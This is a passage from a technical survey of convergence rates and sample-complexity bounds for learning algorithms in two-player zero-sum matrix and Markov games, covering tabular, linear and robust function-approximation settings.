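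Cai and colleagues apply this when each player sees only the payoff of its chosen action. Their algorithm estimates the losses of all actions by dividing the observed loss by the chosen action's probability, as Nash V-learning does. It also requires every action to have a probability of at least $1/(At^2)$ in round $t$. This minimum limits how strongly the entropy term can affect an action with probability near zero, but would not stop the cycling by itself. It shrinks over time so that the players can get arbitrarily close to any equilibrium.

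With high probability, in every round $t$ the gap of that round's policies is at most of order $\sqrt A\,t^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 256 times as many rounds, whereas the average policies of ordinary bandit algorithms need four times as many. This was the first such rate for matrix games with payoff-only feedback, and how much it could be improved remained an open question.

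### Near equilibrium there is little to learn

Some of it was, as Fiegel and colleagues showed in 2025 with a family of two-action games. The learner's average losses are

$$M^{\varepsilon}=\begin{pmatrix}2/3-\varepsilon&1/3+\varepsilon\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix},$$

where each actual loss is 0 or 1. The opponent's equilibrium policy is the even mixture for every small $\varepsilon$. The learner's is not: it should choose its first action with probability 0.59 if $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 0.43 if $\varepsilon=-0.05$.

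If the opponent mixes evenly, both of the learner's actions lose exactly half the time in either game, so the learner can play forever without finding out which game it is in. It gets information only when the opponent picks 1 with some other probability, $1/2+\delta$. The average loss of the learner's first action then differs between the two games by $4\delta\varepsilon$, and detecting this difference takes on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ observations.

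But $\delta$ must be small for play to converge, since the gap is at least proportional to $|\delta|$. A learner who does not know the sign of $\varepsilon$ also has a gap proportional to $|\varepsilon|$ in one of the two games. A gap of order $g$ after $t$ rounds therefore requires $t\,g^2g^2\gtrsim1$, so $g$ is at least of order $t^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, telling $\varepsilon=0.05$ from $-0.05$ takes 1,600 observations if the opponent plays a single action, and 160,000 if it stays within 0.05 of the even mixture.

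The proof formalizes uncoupled learning by assuming that neither player sees the opponent's move, and it holds even if the players share a random seed. The bound $t^{-1/4}$ applies to the root-mean-square gap, and therefore to guarantees that hold in every round with high probability. For the expected gap the bound is $t^{-1/3}$, because rare rounds of very bad play count for less in an ordinary average than in an average of squares.

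### Reaching the limit

The simplest matching algorithm uses such rare rounds. In round $t$, both players explore with probability $t^{-1/2}$, each by running one step of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Otherwise they play the averages of their exploratory policies. After a million rounds they have explored about 2,000 times, so the averages are within about $1/\sqrt{2000}\approx0.02$ of equilibrium, ignoring constants. The players need a common random seed to explore in the same rounds. They must also compute averages, which last-iterate convergence was supposed to make unnecessary.

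Fiegel and colleagues' second algorithm avoids both by pulling the policies towards the uniform mixture, but its regularisation strength, of order $T^{-1/4}$, depends on the total number of rounds $T$. If $T$ is a million, then, again ignoring constants, the bound on the gap is 0.03 at the end but 0.3 after 10,000 rounds, and it gives no information before round 1,000.

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes these restrictions. Its algorithm reaches a rate of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, in every round with high probability, without a shared seed or a known horizon. It replaces the entropy with the log-barrier $-\sum_a\ln\mu(a)$, which is far less sensitive to the estimates for rare actions.

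Suppose the learner plays an action of probability 0.001 and suffers a loss of 1, so the loss estimate is 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.01, exponential weights multiply that probability by $e^{-10}$, about 1/22,000. The log-barrier instead adds $0.01\times1000=10$ to the reciprocal of the probability, which rises from 1,000 to 1,010, so the probability falls by about 1%. Because the log-barrier prevents any single observation from changing a probability by a large factor, the proof can give a guarantee with high probability rather than in expectation. The players need not know the horizon because a new analysis lets the regularisation weaken over time. The 2026 paper does not compute the constants but describes them as probably high in theory.

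### Best responses at two speeds

In a stochastic game each state has its own matrix, and the entries contain future values that the players are still estimating. An older approach, which Ozdaglar and colleagues present in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, handles this by learning at two speeds. In the version where the opponent's moves are hidden, each player keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions and a value $v(s)$ for each state. On a visit to $s$ the player does three things:

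1. It draws an action with probabilities proportional to $\exp(q(s,a)/\tau)$, a smoothed best response with temperature $\tau$. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 with $\tau=0.1$ give the better action a probability of 0.88.
2. It moves $q(s,a)$ for the chosen action towards the payoff plus the discounted value of the next state, in fairly large steps.
3. It moves $v(s)$ towards the average of its action estimates, in much smaller steps.

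The value estimates hardly change while the action estimates adapt, so the players at each state face an almost fixed matrix game, in which smoothed best responses settle. The slow updates then approximate Shapley's method, which repeatedly solves the matrix games and uses the results to update the matrices. Each player estimates its own values, and the two estimates for a state may not sum to zero at first, so the proof must also show that their sum converges to zero.

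If play keeps returning to every state and the temperature falls slowly enough, the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1. This result is asymptotic and gives no bound on how long convergence takes. Cai and colleagues add that for one such method, the decentralised Q-learning that Sayin, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, the proof covers the value estimates but does not establish whether the policies keep cycling.

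### Rates for stochastic games

Cai and colleagues obtained a finite-time convergence rate by running their regularised matrix-game algorithm at every state, with slowly changing value estimates. They assume ergodicity, as UCSG did for its $\sqrt T$ bound. Let $L$ be the longest average time to get from one state to another under any pair of stationary policies. With discounted payoffs, the gap in round $t$ is of order $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any $\nu>0$, but the constant contains $L^{2+1/\nu}$. For $\nu=1$, the rate is $t^{-1/10}$ and the factor is $L^3$.

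Without the assumption, we cannot expect convergence at every state, because some states may be almost unreachable. Cai and colleagues add exploration bonuses and prove what they call path convergence. They consider the gap of the players' mixtures in the matrix of each visited state, computed as if both will play an equilibrium from the next step on, and show that the average of these gaps falls as $t^{-1/10}$. This limits cycling at frequently visited states and brings the average payoff to the value of the game, but a good policy at one step may still be followed by bad ones.

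The number of steps with a local gap above $u$ is at most of order $S^2A^3/u^9$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the discount. For the two-room game with $u=0.1$, this expression is already 32 billion.

In October 2026, Zhang, in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, brought the rate under the same reachability assumption to $t^{-1/4}$, the limit for matrix games. The difficulty in the earlier method was that one set of value estimates had two jobs. The estimates had to change fast to become accurate, and slowly so that each state's matrix stayed nearly fixed for the policies learning it. Zhang's algorithm, ARTD, keeps two sets:

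1. The players hold the values $w$ that define the matrices fixed until play has visited every state at least once.
2. On each visit to a state, each player updates its policy there with a log-barrier step of strength $\tau$, based on the payoff plus the discounted $w$ of the next state.
3. On the same visit, a second estimate $z$ moves quickly towards that sum.
4. Once every state has had a visit, $w$ moves towards $z$ by a strictly limited amount, and $\tau$ decreases. The decrease is smaller if $w$ is still far from $z$.

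Each player can work out the common payoff from its own, and both see the same states. They therefore hold identical copies of $w$, $z$ and $\tau$ without communicating. With discount factor $\gamma$, the gap is with high probability at most of order

$$\frac{(A+B)(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\,t^{1/4}}$$

in every round and from every starting state, apart from logarithms. The players need not know $L$. The exponent comes from the step size for updating $w$, which is proportional to $\tau^4$ once $\tau$ is small. Each round of visits to all states lowers $\tau$ by at most a fraction of that order, so reaching a given $\tau$ takes about $\tau^{-4}$ such rounds.

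The other factors are still large. For two actions per player, $\gamma=0.9$ and $L=10$, the bound drops below the largest possible gap only after about 280 million steps, even with constants and logarithms left out.

### Faster convergence when the moves are visible

The obstacle in Fiegel and colleagues' games disappears if the learner sees the opponent's moves, because it can then record losses separately for each pair of actions. Some entries of the loss matrix differ by $2\varepsilon$ between the two games, so the learner can tell the games apart even when the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* that the current policies then converge at the rate $t^{-1/2}$.

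The players cannot simply drop pairs of actions that look bad. Take the losses

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\1&0&-\varepsilon\\0&\varepsilon&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left pair is an equilibrium, and the bottom-right pair has a gap of $2\varepsilon$. The players can measure $\varepsilon$ only by playing one of the two pairs whose payoffs contain it, but each of those has a gap of $1+\varepsilon$. Mixing in uniform exploration produces the data but slows the rate to $t^{-1/4}$.

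Hait and colleagues' PMO-LB algorithm runs in epochs of doubling length. At the start of each epoch, each player estimates the payoff matrix using data from the previous epoch, adds a log-barrier for both players, and solves the resulting game. The barrier makes an action rare only if it looks worse than the alternatives by a margin inversely proportional to its probability. Payoffs of rare actions are poorly estimated, and this margin is wide enough to allow for the errors. With $d$ actions per player, the gap is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$. In two simulated security games, of size 61 × 21 and 39 × 35, PMO-LB had a smaller gap than five other methods over ten million rounds. Four of those methods did not use the opponent's moves, so the comparison mostly confirms that observing them is useful.

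*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026), an earlier paper by ARTD's author, improved the bound to order $\sqrt{d/t}$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With 100 actions per player, this reduces the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy by a factor of a million.

In this method, each player updates a learning policy in the background but plays a running average of its past learning policies, so the average is its current policy. The learning policies must be evaluated against each other, but the observed payoffs come from play between the averages. Each player corrects for this by weighting each payoff by how much more or less likely the opponent's learning policy was to make the move it made than the opponent's average policy. This requires seeing the opponent's move.

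### When the other player stops following the algorithm

All the convergence rates above assume that both players follow the algorithm. Each method offers a different fallback if one of them stops.

| Method | Opponent's moves | Rate of the current policies | Guarantee if the opponent departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy regularisation, matrix games | Hidden | $t^{-1/8}$ | Average external regret of order $t^{-1/8}$ against anyone |
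| Entropy regularisation, every state reachable | Hidden | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | Best response if the opponent's policy converges |
| Entropy regularisation with bonuses, any game | Hidden | $t^{-1/10}$, local gaps only | Value of the game, stated without a rate |
| Joint exploration with a shared seed, matrix games | Hidden | $t^{-1/4}$ | None |
| Log-barrier, matrix games | Hidden | $t^{-1/4}$ | Best response to a fixed policy |
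| Two-speed best responses | Hidden | None proved | Best response if the opponent's policy converges |
| ARTD, every state reachable | Hidden | $t^{-1/4}$ | Best response if the opponent's policy converges |
| PMO-LB, matrix games | Visible | $d^2t^{-1/2}$ | None proved |
| Averaged learning policies, matrix games | Visible | $\sqrt{d/t}$ | None proved |

Only the algorithm in the first row has a proved rate against every opponent, and that guarantee is weak. Over a million rounds, a rate of $t^{-1/8}$ allows total regret of order 178,000, while an ordinary bandit algorithm keeps it to order 1,000. The guarantee is weaker because the algorithm must react gently enough for play to converge.

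The third row is less certain than it looks. Cai and colleagues remark that their algorithm inherits V-learning's guarantee against arbitrary opponents, but it keeps the form of the learning rate that Nash V-learning uses in self-play, while V-OL gets the guarantee from a faster rate.

The theorems for the log-barrier method and ARTD also apply to the imaginary game with an irrelevant opponent, so both learners approach a best response to a fixed opponent policy at the rate $t^{-1/4}$. Zhang also proves that ARTD approaches a best response when the opponent's policy converges, but gives no rate. Neither result covers an opponent whose policy does not converge.

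An opponent who knows the shared seed can exploit the learner. In matching pennies, the opponent can pick 1 whenever the learner explores and 2 otherwise. The learner's average then approaches always picking 1, and the learner loses nearly every round.

The faster methods remain unsafe even when each player can see the other's moves. In Zhang's method for matrix games, each player runs both halves of the algorithm to compute the other's policies. If the opponent departs from the algorithm, the corrections refer to policies that nobody is playing.

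An opponent can exploit PMO-LB because it uses only the previous epoch's data and sets the estimate for any unseen action pair to 0. Suppose the learner's first action gives a loss of 0 if the opponent picks 1 and a loss of 1 if the opponent picks 2, while the second action always gives a loss of 1/2. The second action is the equilibrium choice. If the opponent picks 1 throughout one epoch, the first action looks best. The opponent can then pick 2 throughout the next epoch, and the learner loses almost 1 per round. After that epoch the second action looks best, so the learner loses 1/2 per round while the opponent goes back to picking 1. If the opponent keeps repeating this cycle, the learner's Nash-value regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

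## How the bounds grow with the size of the game

Two self-play algorithms whose error shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$ can still differ a billionfold in the number of episodes their proofs require. The difference comes from the factors for the states, the actions and the length of the game, which papers express in different units.

### Converting the units

Many papers count steps, $T$, while others count episodes, $K$. Because $T=KH$, the bound of $\sqrt{H^3S^2ABT}$ that Bai and Jin prove for the total duality gap of VI-ULCB equals $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}$. A sample complexity in steps is $H$ times as large as one in episodes, so the $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ steps of Li and colleagues amount to $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same as for Nash-VI. Bai and Jin's lower bound on the total gap is of order $\sqrt{H^2S(A+B)T}$, or $\sqrt{H^3S(A+B)K}$, which corresponds to $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.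 Their summary of results mistakenly gives $H^2$ instead of $H^3$, but Liu and colleagues give the correct exponent in the Nash-VI paper.

Some papers count the states at one step. Others, such as the November 2026 paper on hidden moves by Liu and colleagues, count the states over all $H$ steps, which gives a total of $HS$ if every step has $S$ states.

Xie and colleagues give both players the same $A$ actions, so the $A^2$ in their formulas is $AB$ here.

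The papers also scale payoffs differently. Appel and Kosoy cap the total payoff of an episode at 1, while the others allow a payoff of up to 1 at every step, so Appel and Kosoy's bound must be multiplied by $H$ to compare it with the others.

With a regret bound of $c\sqrt K$, the average regret per episode is at most $\varepsilon$ after $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $c^3/\varepsilon^3$ episodes for a bound of $cK^{2/3}$.

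### The tabular bounds on one scale

The table uses $S$ states per step and payoffs between 0 and 1 per step. In self-play, the error is the duality gap of the policy pair the algorithm returns. For a single learner, it is the average regret per episode. The example has $H=10$, $S=100$ and $A=B=10$, and the numbers omit constants and logarithms. An error of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible payoff in an episode. Bounds for games without restarts depend on a diameter or a bias span instead of $H$, so they can't be compared on this scale.

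| Setting | Algorithm | Measure | Episodes for error ε | Example, ε = 1 | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | VI-ULCB | Duality gap | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ | Not guaranteed |
| Self-play | Nash-VI, ME-Nash-QL | Duality gap | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ | Yes |
| Self-play | V-learning | Duality gap | $H^5S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\cdot10^8$ | Yes |
| Self-play | Lower bound | Duality gap | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\cdot10^6$ | |
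| Visible moves | Q-OL (gap in the proof) | Nash-value regret | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ | Yes |
| Visible moves | OMNI-VI-online | Nash-value regret | $H^4(SAB)^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{16}$ | Yes |
| Visible moves | Episodic posterior sampling | Nash-value regret, average over the prior | $H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ | Yes, if the posterior is easy to sample |
| Hidden moves | V-OL | Nash-value regret | $H^6SA/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^9$ | Yes |
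| Hidden moves, fixed opponent | Epoch V-learning | External regret | $H^6SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ | Yes |
| Hidden moves | Candidate value tables, November 2026 | Empirical Nash-value regret | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ | No |
| Opponent replies to each action | Halfspace models | Regret against the turn-based value | $H^4S^3A/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ | No |
| One learner | Lower bound | Nash-value regret | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ | |

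### Reading the numbers

In the example, the leading term for Nash-VI is twenty times smaller than the one for V-learning. V-learning has the smaller term only if

$$\frac{AB}{A+B}>H^2,$$

which takes more than 200 actions per player in a game of ten steps. The form with $\max(A,B)$ gave a threshold of 100 earlier, but the bounds are too coarse to settle a factor of two. Tian and colleagues noted in 2020 that the original Nash V-learning reaches $H^5S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ if each player's bandit algorithm merely reacts more strongly to losses, by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

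At $\varepsilon=1$, however, the second term in Nash-VI's bound, of order $H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon$, is $10^9$ episodes, more than V-learning's full bound of $2\cdot10^8$. Nash-VI has the smaller bound once $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.2. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, Nash-VI needs $2\cdot10^{11}$ episodes and V-learning $2\cdot10^{12}$. The guarantee for ME-Nash-QL holds only after about $SABH^9=10^{13}$ episodes in this game.

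For hidden moves, the two formulas are equal when $\varepsilon=H/S$, which is 0.1 here. The $\sqrt K$ algorithm has the smaller bound only beyond

$$K=H^3S^4A=10^{12}$$

episodes, when both bounds allow an average regret of 1% of the largest payoff. By then the algorithm's list of candidate tables would have about $(HK)^{HS}=10^{13{,}000}$ entries.

Q-OL, which has access to the opponent's moves, has a smaller bound than V-OL only if the required error is below $H/B$. This threshold is 1 in the example and 0.01 with 1,000 opponent actions.

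A fixed error $\varepsilon$ is a smaller share of the largest payoff in a longer game, so bounds for a fixed $\varepsilon$ may make long games look harder than they are. If we instead set $\varepsilon=fH$, a fixed fraction $f$ of the largest payoff, the bound is $HSAB/f^2$ episodes for Nash-VI, $H^3S(A+B)/f^2$ for V-learning and $H^3SA/f^3$ for V-OL. Doubling the length of the game then doubles the bound for Nash-VI and multiplies the other two by eight.

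### Where the lower bounds come from

The lower bound for one learner is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ if $S$ counts all states, or $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ if $S$ counts the states at each step. It comes from one-player problems, which are games where the opponent has only one action.

A simple problem shows why these powers of $H$, $S$ and $A$ appear. During the first half of an episode, the learner may wait in a start state for any number of steps. It then moves to one of $S$ states and picks one of $A$ actions there. With probability 1/2 this leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step of the second half, and otherwise to one that gives no reward. For one combination of leaving time, state and action, the probability of reaching the rewarding state is higher, at $1/2+\Delta$.

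There are about $HSA$ combinations, ignoring constants, and finding the right one raises the expected payoff by $\Delta H/2$. A learner who wants to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff must detect a difference of $\Delta\approx2\varepsilon/H$, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tries, of order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, for each combination. The total is

$$HSA\times\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

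In the example, this means 10,000 combinations with 100 tries each.

Bai and Jin get a lower bound for self-play by giving one player only a single dummy action. The problem needs $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if that player is the opponent, and $H^3SB/\varepsilon^2$ if it is the learner. An algorithm that works for every game must handle both cases, so it needs at least the larger number, which is at least half of $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$. In the example, the bound for Nash-VI is 5 times $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ because it has $AB$ in place of $A+B$, and the bound for V-learning is 100 times as large because it has $H^5$ in place of $H^3$.

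These arguments combine two one-player problems, so they cannot show that the interaction between the players makes learning harder. In very short games it does not. Bai and Jin match the dependence on $S(A+B)$ in games with one simultaneous step, and in turn-based games where each player moves once, when performance is measured by external regret. A player that moves only once can estimate without bias what its other actions would have earned. In longer games, these estimates are biased because the payoff of an untried action also depends on how both players would have continued.

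When a single learner cannot see the opponent's moves, the $\sqrt K$ upper bound on regret is $H\sqrt S$ times the lower bound. In the example, this is a factor of 100 in the regret, which corresponds to a factor of 10,000 in the number of episodes.

A designer may also want equilibria for several games that differ only in their payoffs. Liu and colleagues' paper on Nash-VI gives an algorithm for this, VI-Zero, which explores with all payoffs set to zero and solves the games afterwards. It needs $H^4SAB\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for $N$ games. In the example, a thousand games take about $7\cdot10^8$ episodes, while a thousand separate runs of Nash-VI take $10^{10}$, counting only the leading term of its bound.

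### Replacing the table with a linear model

All these bounds grow at least in proportion to $S$. In a game with $10^{20}$ states per step, a learner will never see most states even once, so it has to carry over what it learns from one state to others. Xie and colleagues do this with a linear model. For every state and pair of actions, the learner knows in advance a feature vector $\phi(s,a,b)$ with $d$ entries, and the game satisfies

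$$r_h(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^{\top}\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^{\top}\mu_h(s').$$

The vectors $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h(s')$ are unknown. If the features are non-negative and add up to 1, the formulas describe a mixture of $d$ types of situation. Each type has its own unknown payoff and distribution of next states, and $\phi(s,a,b)$ gives the known share of each type.

At the start of the two-step game, equal picks lead to state X and different picks to state Y. We can describe this with $d=2$, using the features $(1,0)$ for equal picks and $(0,1)$ for different ones. After seeing once where (1,1) leads, the learner also knows where (2,2) leads, which a table would have to record separately. But this description works only if the two pairs are interchangeable. If (2,2) led to Y instead, no choice of $\mu_1$ would fit the game and the guarantee would not apply.

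The assumption makes the Q-values linear in the features for every pair of policies:

$$Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^{\top}\Big(\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')\,V_{h+1}^{\mu,\nu}(s')\Big).$$

The learner therefore must estimate only $d$ numbers per step, however many states there are. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that assuming linear payoffs and transitions is strictly stronger than assuming linear Q-values. They suspect that efficient learning needs the stronger assumption, because even one-player problems can be hard when values are only close to linear.

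### How OMNI-VI learns

OMNI-VI estimates the Q-values by least squares. In the version for an arbitrary opponent, the learner prepares each episode by working backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it does the following:

1. Add up the features of the moves that occurred at this step in past episodes, in the matrix $\Lambda=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$.
2. Fit the weights $w=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i\,[\,r_i+V_{h+1}(s_i')\,]$, where $r_i$ and $s_i'$ are the payoff and next state that followed.
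3. Set the upper estimate to $Q_h(s,a,b)=\phi^{\top}w+\beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, limited to the range of possible payoffs.
4. Solve the matrix $Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ as a zero-sum game, use its value as $V_h(s)$, and play the learner's half of the solution.

The bonus is the second part of the estimate in step 3. If each state and pair of actions has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, then $\Lambda$ only counts visits and the bonus after $n$ visits is $\beta/\sqrt{1+n}$. This is the kind of bonus the tabular algorithms use. With shared features, the bonus is small whenever past data cover the direction of $\phi$, even if the state is new.

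The regression in step 2 uses the feature vector $\phi_i$ of the pair of actions played, which depends on the opponent's action. If the opponent's moves are hidden, the learner cannot compute $\phi_i$, so it cannot run the regression.

The self-play version also keeps lower estimates and draws both players' moves from a coarse correlated equilibrium. A tiny change in the matrices can greatly change the value of such an equilibrium. Suppose the opponent's lower estimates are 0 for both of its actions, while the learner's upper estimate is 0 if the opponent picks 1 and 1 if the opponent picks 2. Raising one of the opponent's estimates by a millionth determines which action it prefers, and so whether the learner's value is 0 or 1. The proof needs bounds that hold for all value functions the algorithm might produce. The usual argument checks a fine grid of functions and extends the result to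 their neighbours, which fails when the value can jump like this. Xie and colleagues therefore round the estimates to a grid inside the algorithm before computing the equilibrium. The resulting strategies are still almost an equilibrium for the original matrices. The one-player version does not need rounding, since the value of a zero-sum matrix game changes by at most as much as its entries do.

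OMNI-VI does not have to compute anything for states that never occur. Its running time is polynomial in $H$, $K$, $d$ and the number of actions, but the number of actions does not appear in its regret bound.

### The price of a dimension

For both tasks, Xie and colleagues prove a bound of

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^3T}\big)=\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}\big)$$

on the total duality gap or on the Nash-value regret. As with tables, it comes from adding up bonuses. The sum of $\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ over $K$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{dK}$, because each new feature vector makes the matrix $\Lambda$ larger in its own direction. The factor $\beta$ is of order $dH$. Over $H$ steps, the bonuses add up to

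$$H\cdot dH\cdot\sqrt{dK}=\sqrt{d^3H^4K}.$$

The algorithm computes the regression target $V_{h+1}$ from the same episodes it uses in the regression, so the bonus has to cover every function that $V_{h+1}$ could be. These functions depend on a $d\times d$ matrix, so the logarithm of their number is proportional to $d^2$ and $\beta$ is proportional to $d$. If $V_{h+1}$ did not depend on the data, $\beta$ could be of order $\sqrt d\,H$. VI-ULCB has an extra factor of $\sqrt S$ for a similar reason.

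In known special cases, no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{dH^2T}$ (tables) or $\sqrt{d^2T}$ (one-step linear problems). Compared with these limits, the bound for OMNI-VI has extra factors of $\sqrt H$ and $\sqrt d$.

A table has $d=SAB$, which is 10,000 in the example. OMNI-VI would then need $d^3H^4=10^{16}$ episodes to reach an error of 1, compared with $10^7$ for the leading term of Nash-VI. The linear bound is smaller only when $d<(SAB/H)^{1/3}$, which is 10 here. The linear model becomes attractive in games too large for a table. With $d=50$ and $H=10$, its bound is about $10^9$ episodes whether the game has a thousand states or $10^{20}$.

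### Better dependence on the dimension

Chen, Zhou and Gu reduced the self-play bound to $\tilde O(dH\sqrt T)$, or $\sqrt{d^2H^3K}$, in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games*, and proved a matching lower bound. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they study linear mixture games. In these games, the learner knows a feature vector for each combination of state, pair of actions and next state, and the transition probability is the inner product of that vector with a single unknown vector of $d$ numbers. One example is a game that is an unknown blend of $d$ known simulators. With $d=50$ and $H=10$, the bound is $2.5\cdot10^6$ episodes for an error of 1. This is only roughly comparable with the figure for OMNI-VI, because $d$ counts different things in the two models.

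More recent work adds robustness, so that policies learned in a simulator also work when the real game differs from it somewhat. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, allow the next-state distribution of each of the $d$ types to differ from the simulator's by up to $\sigma$ in total variation distance. For games with several players, they prove a regret of

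$$\tilde O\Big(dH\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\sqrt K\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest uncertainty level of any player. For small $\sigma$ this is $\sqrt{d^2H^4K}$, which is a factor of $\sqrt d$ below OMNI-VI. With $d=50$ it means fifty times fewer episodes. Earlier linear work on several players had $\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$.

The bound improves when $\sigma$ is large because the worst case then limits the total payoff anyone can get. Suppose the environment may move a probability of $\sigma$ at every step to a state where the payoff is zero from then on. In the worst case, the game then lasts about $1/\sigma$ steps on average, so estimates of the total payoff can be off by less.

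The factor $d$ in this bound requires an additional assumption on the features and transitions. The result also requires the game to contain a state of value zero, like the failure state in this example. Zheng and Lin prove that without a condition like the second, the regret can grow as $\sigma HK$, because the simulator may never generate the states that matter in the worst case.

The result concerns coarse correlated equilibria. In ordinary zero-sum games, their marginals form a Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't necessarily follow when each player guards against its own worst case. For example, if an uncertain transition decides whether the opponent pays the learner 0 or 1, the cautious learner assumes it will receive 0 and the cautious opponent assumes it will pay 1, so their values no longer add up to zero.

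*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) also uses linear models for robust games with many states. It focuses on the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Zheng and Lin describe another way to limit that growth, in which each player has features only for its own actions. They say this departs from the linear model used for a single decision-maker, and that combining it with robustness is still an open problem.

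### General function classes

A neural network is not linear in any features known beforehand. Huang, Lee, Wang and Yang extended the theory to general function classes in 2022, in *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, and Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, add robustness. The learner starts with a class of candidate Q-functions, such as all functions that a given network can represent. Apart from the robust part, the method of Zhou and Wei repeats these steps:

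1. Keep the candidates that are consistent with the data. A candidate's value for a state and pair of actions should match the payoff plus the candidate's own value for the next state. The mismatch is its residual, and the learner removes candidates whose squared residuals are too large.
2. Choose the remaining candidate with the highest value at the start of the game.
3. Solve its matrix game at each state and play the resulting policies. In some episodes, let one player look for a good response to the other instead, so that the data also cover deviations.

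In place of $S$ or $d$, the regret bound contains a measure of how often a candidate's residuals can be small on all earlier data and large on new data. With a table, this can happen once for every entry, since no entry gives information about another, so the measure is of order $HSAB$, or $10^5$ in the example. For a linear class, a residual that is close to zero in $d$ independent directions is close to zero in every direction, so the measure is about $d\log K$. With $d=50$ and a million episodes, that is about 700.

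Zhou and Wei recover the usual growth with $\sqrt K$. Their theorem for general classes depends on how well the class and the data cover the game, and their main fully specified result for large games is for the linear case. They also use a weaker measure of success than Xie and colleagues. It compares the payoff of the two policies, played against each other in the worst permitted environment, with the robust value of the game. Positive and negative differences can cancel, as they can for Nash-value regret in self-play. Zhou and Wei state that a small sum of these differences does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium.

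### Robust linear bandits

The dimension can also enter a bound when there are no states. In a linear bandit, which is a one-step problem, each action has known features, and its average payoff is the product of those features and an unknown vector. In the robust version, nature picks each action's outcome distribution from a set, as in Appel and Kosoy's models of games. Linear conditions with unknown coefficients define these sets. For example, a condition might require an action's average payoff to be at least the product of its features and an unknown vector.

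Let $Z$ be the dimension of the class of models. An earlier bound on the regret over $T$ rounds grew as $Z^2\sqrt T$, and Appel and Kosoy reduce this to $Z\sqrt T$. For $Z=50$, ignoring all other factors, the number of rounds needed to guarantee an average regret of 0.1 per round falls from 625 million to 250,000.

The power of $Z$ cannot be lower. When every set contains only one distribution, the problem is an ordinary linear bandit, whose lower bound of $\sqrt{d^2T}$ is already proportional to the dimension.
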